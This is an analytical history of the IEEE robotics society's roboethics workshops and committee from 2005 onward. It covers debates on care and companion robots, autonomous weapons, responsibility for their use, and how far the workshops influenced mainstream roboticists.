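In Japan in 2009, care robots raised economic hopes as well as ethical problems. The Machine Industry Memorial Foundation, a think tank, predicted that robots could fill the jobs of 3.5 million people by 2025. It said robots that monitored old people's health could save 2.1 trillion yen, about $21 billion, in insurance payments in 2025, and that others might save caregivers more than an hour a day by reading aloud or helping with bathing. Capurro, who reproduces the forecast, asks what "more important things" people would do with the time. In 2020, Prescott and Robillard judged that most settings had barely begun to use social robots.

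They do find evidence of benefits. Home companion robots have reduced loneliness. Shibata's robot seal, Paro, is meant to calm residents of long-term care homes, and researchers have used other robots to teach social skills, especially to autistic children. Attachment to a robot could give a child who finds people difficult a reason to keep practising. But the people who could benefit most may also be the easiest to mislead, since some young children and some older adults with cognitive impairment were confused about whether a robot was alive.

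Prescott and Robillard also question whether a relationship has to be mutual to be good. People admire celebrities who have never heard of them and value pets that are hardly their equals, and caring for a vulnerable relative is often one-sided. They see a greater ethical risk when a relationship with a robot is intense, emotional, competitive or unequal in the robot's favour. By that test, the main problem with a robot that uses its owner's affection to sell things is that it works against the owner's interests, and its lack of feeling is secondary. The comparison with pets is limited, however, because other people can log in to a robot.

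Scheutz later gave more weight to the benefits. In *Examining attachment to robots* (2022), Law, Chita-Tegmark, Scheutz and colleagues include companionship and well-being among the possible gains from attachment, but still list one-way bonds and subconscious influence among the risks. They recommend rethinking what a relationship with a robot is, so that people can keep the benefits and reduce the harm.

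Research on robots designed to inspire love has been particularly hard to do. Arkin, in *Ethics and Autonomous Systems*, calls government funding for it "a complete nonstarter" and recalls that a 2015 conference workshop in Malaysia was declared illegal. Companies are therefore left to develop these robots with little independent evidence of how they affect people.

### Could a robot fight more lawfully than a soldier?

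Attachment can also be dangerous on the battlefield. Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, cites reports of soldiers taking excessive risks under enemy fire to save their robots. Armies use bomb-disposal robots so that soldiers don't have to risk their lives, and a soldier who runs out to rescue one defeats that purpose. After another robot was destroyed, a commander wrote a letter of condolence to its manufacturer.

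The main dispute about military robots was whether they should ever decide to kill. The Kobe call for papers included warfare, but no document shows that a paper on it was presented there. Arkin had spoken about warfare in Barcelona, but only the title of that talk is on record. He and his critics are better known for arguments they made elsewhere.

Arkin begins by noting that human soldiers sometimes show poor judgement, act carelessly or commit atrocities. He finds the present level of civilian casualties "utterly unacceptable". He argues that a robot feels no fear, anger or frustration, can process more information faster, and can take risks for civilians that no sane soldier would. If a car fails to stop at a checkpoint, a frightened soldier may shoot the driver, but a robot could wait until somebody in the car opened fire, because it has no life to lose. Arkin proposes an "ethical governor",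 software that would apply the rules of engagement to decisions about using force.

Arkin claims only that robots may be able to follow the law better than people. If they can't, he says, somebody must find another way to protect civilians. He compares the robots to driverless cars, which could save lives because human drivers are so dangerous. Unlike most road users, though, an enemy has a strong reason to try to fool the machine.

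Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, doubted that robots could choose their targets properly. In *Robots of death*, Sharkey (2009) warned that the world was "sleepwalking" towards robots that decide whom to kill. More than 4,000 robots were then serving in Iraq, some of them armed, and the US Congress wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The law of war requires fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians. A sensor may detect a man with a rifle, but whether he is a soldier, a farmer guarding his sheep or somebody trying to surrender depends on context. This is a strong objection to deploying such weapons before they can make the distinction, though better machines might eventually learn to make it.

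Perceiving the scene correctly might not be enough. George Bekey, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, imagines a robot that has orders to destroy a house where enemy soldiers are staying, but detects many children inside (Bekey, in *Robots and Ethics*). Bekey thinks that a robot with the computers of the time would most likely freeze, unable to reconcile the order with its instructions to spare civilians. Freezing is not a bad result in this case, and Arkin could reply that a frightened or angry soldier might have done worse. But if a robot froze while it was protecting people, they could be killed.

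Scheutz also doubts that rules like those in Arkin's governor can cover situations their designers did not foresee. He thinks affect might help a machine judge how good or bad a new situation is. Scheutz wanted to give robots emotion, while his fellow organiser Arkin considered its absence an advantage. Arkin came closer to Scheutz's view in his work on a simulated form of guilt, which would restrict a robot's weapons after the robot had done unexpected harm.

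In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, the commander could not predict its choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to answer for such deaths, so it is wrong to use these weapons. Arkin regards them as the next generation of precision-guided munitions, with no free will or moral agency, which would leave people responsible. This is reasonable while the commander can foresee roughly what the weapon will do. But the more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander, so better engineering might make the problem worse. Asaro's legal approach faces the same difficulty when robots learn.

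Asaro raised a different concern in a 2007 talk, "How Just Could a Robot War Be?", at a conference in Enschede in the Netherlands where Arkin and Veruggio also spoke. Robots could make wars easier to start, because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers would face less opposition at home. This objection applies even if Arkin's robots work perfectly. If they halved the number of civilians killed in each war but led states to fight three times as many wars, more civilians would die. Nobody knows whether the effect would be that large, but comparing one robot with one soldier leaves out any change in the number of wars.

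In 2010 Arkin told Dabringer that international discussion of these weapons was overdue. Defining them was a problem in the later talks at the United Nations. Arkin believes that lethal autonomous robots have existed for decades, much as the Americans had argued in Sanremo, while others say nobody has built one yet. By 2016 the talks in Geneva had gone on for more than three years, and Arkin could not say whether they would produce a ban, regulations or nothing.

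Early in his career, Bekey helped to simulate the flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile. The National Science Foundation later funded most of his robotics research, but in the 1990s he also received several large contracts and grants from the Defense Department. Although these supported his laboratory and doctoral students, he grew "increasingly uncomfortable" with work on military robots. He joined the committee because of this discomfort and a long-standing concern about the ethical use of technology.

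Bekey did not reject all military work. He calls himself a patriot and thinks countries need defences. He and the philosophers Patrick Lin and Keith Abney later wrote a study of autonomous military robots and their ethics, funded by the US Office of Naval Research.

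## How the workshops were published and how far they reached roboticists

No formal volume of proceedings seems to exist for any of the three workshops. The papers are separate files, some on the organisers' website and others on the authors' own pages. Later writers cite some of them as if the IEEE had printed them. Pagallo lists Asaro's Rome paper under "Proceedings of the IEEE Conference on Robotics and Automation", and Arkin, in his article for Georgia Tech, lists Veruggio's Barcelona abstract under "Proc. ICRA 2005 Workshop on Roboethics".

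Veruggio's abstract, now in the online archive PhilArchive, has its own page numbers, from 1 to 4, and no volume title. Papers in the main ICRA 2007 programme each received at least two independent reviews, and the IEEE planned to put them in Xplore, its digital library. It is unknown how carefully the organisers checked contributions to the first three workshops. For the fourth, they allowed a week between the deadline for papers and the decisions, according to IEEE RAS's *Fourth Workshop on Roboethics* (2011). A week is long enough to reject unsuitable papers, but hardly long enough for the kind of review that the term "IEEE proceedings" suggests.

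Putting papers online made them free to read, and Pagallo, a lawyer, found and used two of them. But there is no complete set. Of the seven Barcelona talks, only Veruggio's seems to survive in writing. From Rome there are Asaro's paper, Scheutz and Crowell's paper, and Veruggio and Operto's slides, but little more than titles for Takanishi's and Shim's contributions. Scheutz's Kobe argument is easy to find mainly because he expanded it into a book chapter. Nobody seems to have published the discussions, where roboticists would most likely have raised any objections to the talks.

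Shim's paper on the South Korean charter may be the most serious loss, because IRI reports that ten years later it could find no reference to the charter. IRI helps with a smaller gap, the date of the Kobe workshop, which it gives as 17 May 2009, the last day of the conference. That date is plausible because the Rome workshop was also on the last day.

Veruggio and Operto brought release 1.3 of the roadmap to Rome, but the copy that Pagallo cites, from the website's folder of Rome contributions, is release 1.2. A citation of "the 2007 roadmap" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the release number.

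The European project ETHICBOTS kept better records. In *Guest editorial*, Gill and Tamburrini direct readers to an extended abstract of every presentation at the project's first workshop and offer a paperbound book of them. Veruggio and Operto also published their own ideas in a more permanent form. Capurro lists their chapter on the social and ethical implications of robotics in the *Handbook of Robotics*, which Springer published in 2008. The chapter fills 26 pages near the end of a book of about 1,600, but engineers consult the handbook for other reasons, so some of them could come across it by accident.

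### The workshop's place at ICRA 2007

The IEEE programme shows that roboethics was a small part of the Rome conference. Researchers from 57 countries submitted a record 1,818 items, and the organisers accepted 787 papers. They divided the presentations into 168 sessions, with 12 running at a time. The conference also had 19 workshops and three tutorials outside the main programme.

All three plenary talks, which had no competing sessions, were technical. Alain Berthoz spoke on how brains and robots can simplify movement and navigation, Ken Goldberg on automated manufacturing, and Katsushi Ikeuchi on teaching robots by demonstration, including a humanoid that performed Japanese folk dances. The foreword lists about ten research areas that the conference covered, and ethics is not among them.

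On the Saturday, the roboethics workshop ran at the same time as nine other workshops and a tutorial. The other workshops included ones on rehabilitation robots, intelligent vehicles and networks of robots that live alongside people. Many of those who built the machines in Veruggio and Operto's roadmap therefore had a good technical reason to attend a different session. Shibata, who had spoken in Barcelona about artificial emotional creatures, was an organiser of the rehabilitation workshop.

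There are no attendance figures for the roboethics workshops in Barcelona, Rome and Kobe. If all of the roughly 1,300 people at ICRA 2007 in Rome had stayed for the Saturday and split evenly among the eleven events, each event would have had about 120 people. The workshop's actual attendance could have been very different, and even a full room might have contained mostly people who already cared about ethics.

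Roboethics did have supporters among the conference's organisers. Dario, a founding member of the committee, was one of the two general chairs. Christensen, who had proposed a workshop at Sanremo, was a programme co-chair, and Inoue, who had led the Japanese delegation there, was an honorary co-chair. Their support may have helped the workshop get accepted, although Frank Park of Seoul National University was in charge of workshops. Its acceptance is therefore weak evidence of demand from ordinary members. Dario's own workshop that week, organised with Berthoz, was on neurorobotics.

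### A magazine issue and a fourth workshop

In 2011, *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* devoted its March issue to roboethics, which gave the committee's members a better chance of reaching the society's ordinary members. The society sends them the magazine, so the issue could reach roboticists who would never have chosen to attend an ethics workshop. Veruggio and Solis edited the issue with Machiel Van der Loos, a roboticist who had worked on the ethics of neural implants.

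Its seven articles dealt more directly with working robots than much of the Barcelona list did. One described DustCart, a robot that collected rubbish bags in a small Italian town, and the social and legal problems that arose when it operated among people on the streets. David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić examined robots that help patients through social interaction, including the risk of unintentionally deceiving them. Asaro wrote about crimes committed by remote control, where the operator and the robot may be in countries with different laws. Thomas Powers proposed developing machine ethics in small steps, so that engineers could justify each moral capacity as they built it.

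In their editorial, *Roboethics*, Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos (2011) call this the first special issue on the subject and mention a "high number of submissions", but give no figure. It was the first only among engineering magazines, because the *International Review of Information Ethics* had published an issue on ethics in robotics in December 2006, with Cerqui among its editors and an article by Veruggio and Operto. At least three of the seven articles in 2011 also came from people connected with the workshops: Asaro's, Operto's and the one on DustCart, a project of Dario's institute in Pisa. The other four are better evidence that interest had spread.

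The editors left military robots mostly to later issues, saying the subject needed deeper analysis, although a survey article did discuss lethal robots. Space was short, and a magazine for the whole society had reason to be careful with a subject that had divided its members at Sanremo. But unintended military use was the first concern in the committee's founding declaration, and the question was most pressing for the many readers whose work had military funding.

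Veruggio, Solis and Scheutz organised the fourth workshop, held in Shanghai on 13 May 2011 at a conference with the theme "Better Robots, Better Life". The workshop's topics included algorithms for moral behaviour, a machine ethics topic that had not appeared in the Kobe call. The organisers hoped to develop rules for "roboethical quality insurance", presumably meaning assurance, to prevent unethical uses of robots. No such rules appear to have resulted.

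IEEE RAS lists greater ethical awareness among robotics researchers as a long-term objective of the Shanghai workshop, so six years after Barcelona the organisers did not think they had achieved it.

### From roboethics to robot ethics

By the end of 2013 the committee had been renamed the Technical Committee on Robot Ethics and had mostly new leaders. Veruggio and Takanishi had replaced Dario and Tanie as co-chairs alongside Arkin, and by 2011 the co-chairs were Veruggio, Solis and Scheutz. IEEE-RAS says the committee is in its "third generation".

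The new name is confusing because Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos had used "robot ethics" in their 2011 editorial to mean machine ethics, as opposed to roboethics. Scheutz (2013), in *What Is Robot Ethics?*, written for the same magazine, uses the term for both. He imagines a robot looking after an elderly person who is in agonising pain and asks for medication. The robot must consult a human supervisor first, but nobody answers, so it has to choose between leaving the person in pain and breaking its rule.

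How the robot should choose is a problem of machine ethics. But somebody also decided to leave a patient with a robot and a single supervisor who might not answer, and that decision belongs to roboethics as Veruggio defined it. A shared name for the two fields makes sense if people who use it consider both problems, though it could also encourage engineers to look for a better algorithm when the patient needs a second supervisor.

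Scheutz calls the field "nascent", without a methodology of its own, and says that nobody has conclusively answered any of the questions he raises. He sees progress in the growing number of experiments on how people judge robots in ethical situations. Scheutz and Crowell had brought this kind of work to Rome in 2007.

The committee was also active at conferences other than ICRA. IEEE RAS's *Robot Ethics*, a 2013 summary of its activities, gives as examples ICRA in 2011, the International Association for Computing and Philosophy in 2011, and AISB, a British society for artificial intelligence, in 2012. Philosophers of computing were probably easier to interest in robot ethics than the engineers at ICRA, but they also needed less persuading that it mattered.

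### Did the series make ethics visible?

Most of those who say that the workshops raised awareness helped to run them. Arkin cites the roadmap as "some evidence of progress" and also mentions the Rome workshop, though he says only that its participants "attempted" to engage society. In their interview with Dabringer, Veruggio and Operto recall that before 2004 the word "roboethics" was in no encyclopedia and not even on Google. Veruggio also points to the IEEE committee and the many books on roboethics as signs that people now took the subject seriously. The word did spread, and it had a Wikipedia page by December 2006. But the organisers created the committee themselves, so its existence is little evidence that other roboticists noticed.

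The clearest examples of outsiders who noticed the workshops are not engineers. Pagallo, who used Asaro's paper and the roadmap, is a legal scholar, and Capurro, who listed the topics of the Kobe workshop, is a philosopher. IRI is more useful evidence because it is a working robotics institute. Its chronology includes all the ICRA workshops, and it describes researchers in terms of Cerqui's three attitudes to ethics, which Veruggio had reported in Barcelona. This shows that the organisers' ideas reached some roboticists, but not that they did so through the workshops, because the institute could equally have found the three attitudes in the roadmap or the 2006 journal article.

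UTCP (2009) cites the IEEE committee as an example of organised work on roboethics in its announcement of the Tokyo workshop that November. This isn't fully independent either, since Takanishi and Solis were involved. The speakers, however, included Kazuhiro Kosuge, a roboticist at Tohoku University and a programme co-chair of ICRA 2007, whose subject was robot development and society. The series needed to reach roboticists like him, but it is unknown whether it did reach him or he came to the subject some other way.

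Roboticists could also encounter roboethics in many other ways. The ETHICBOTS project held workshops in Naples, Pisa and Bonn between October 2006 and September 2007, and two conferences on computing and philosophy discussed roboethics in the summer of 2007. In 2010 two British research councils brought experts together to write five principles for people who design, build and use robots. Because laboratories need funding, a funding body has more influence over them than a workshop does.

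Wars and popular books reached far more people than any of these meetings, so a roboticist could easily have begun to worry about ethics in 2009 without having heard of the committee. American drone strikes in Pakistan increased sharply from 2008. Human operators controlled the drones, but the strikes put killing by machine in the daily news. Arkin notes that Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010. The popular books included David Levy's *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007) and *Moral Machines* (2009) by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen.

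Operto helped to organise the Kobe workshop, but in *Ethics in Advanced Robotics* (2011) she gives the workshops no special credit for the growth in academic and professional interest. She writes that this interest grew "hand in hand" with research on service robots, as robots stopped being confined to places away from people. This seems right. A robot in a nursing home raises questions about privacy and attachment that rarely arise with a factory robot behind a fence, and its builders will hear about them from patients and staff.

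These causes are hard to separate from the workshops because the same people were involved in both. Tamburrini spoke in Barcelona and worked on ETHICBOTS. Veruggio, Arkin and Asaro all spoke at one of the 2007 philosophy conferences. The ICRA workshops were one of several outlets for this small network, and their particular contribution was to give it a place inside the roboticists' own society. The strongest evidence of their influence is the 2011 magazine issue, since two of its three editors had organised workshops, but the committee might have produced the issue without them.

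Robot ethics remained a topic at ICRA. ICRA (2024) announced a full-day workshop on it for 13 May of that year, giving much the same reason as Operto, that robots were moving from laboratories into public places. *Robot Ethics* (Torresen, Laschi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new group of articles in the society's magazine, and ICRA 2026 included another robot ethics workshop.

None of the six editors of that group appears among the organisers or known speakers of the workshops from 2005 to 2009. One of them, Lydia Kavraki, is known for her work on motion planning, which means finding a path for a robot around obstacles. Another, Cecilia Laschi, helped organise a workshop on biomimetic robots at ICRA 2007, held on the same Saturday as the roboethics workshop. Their involvement is better evidence that ethics has reached mainstream roboticists than anything the committee wrote about itself.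 But it came 16 years after Kobe, when the public encountered many more robots and there was more reason to think about them.
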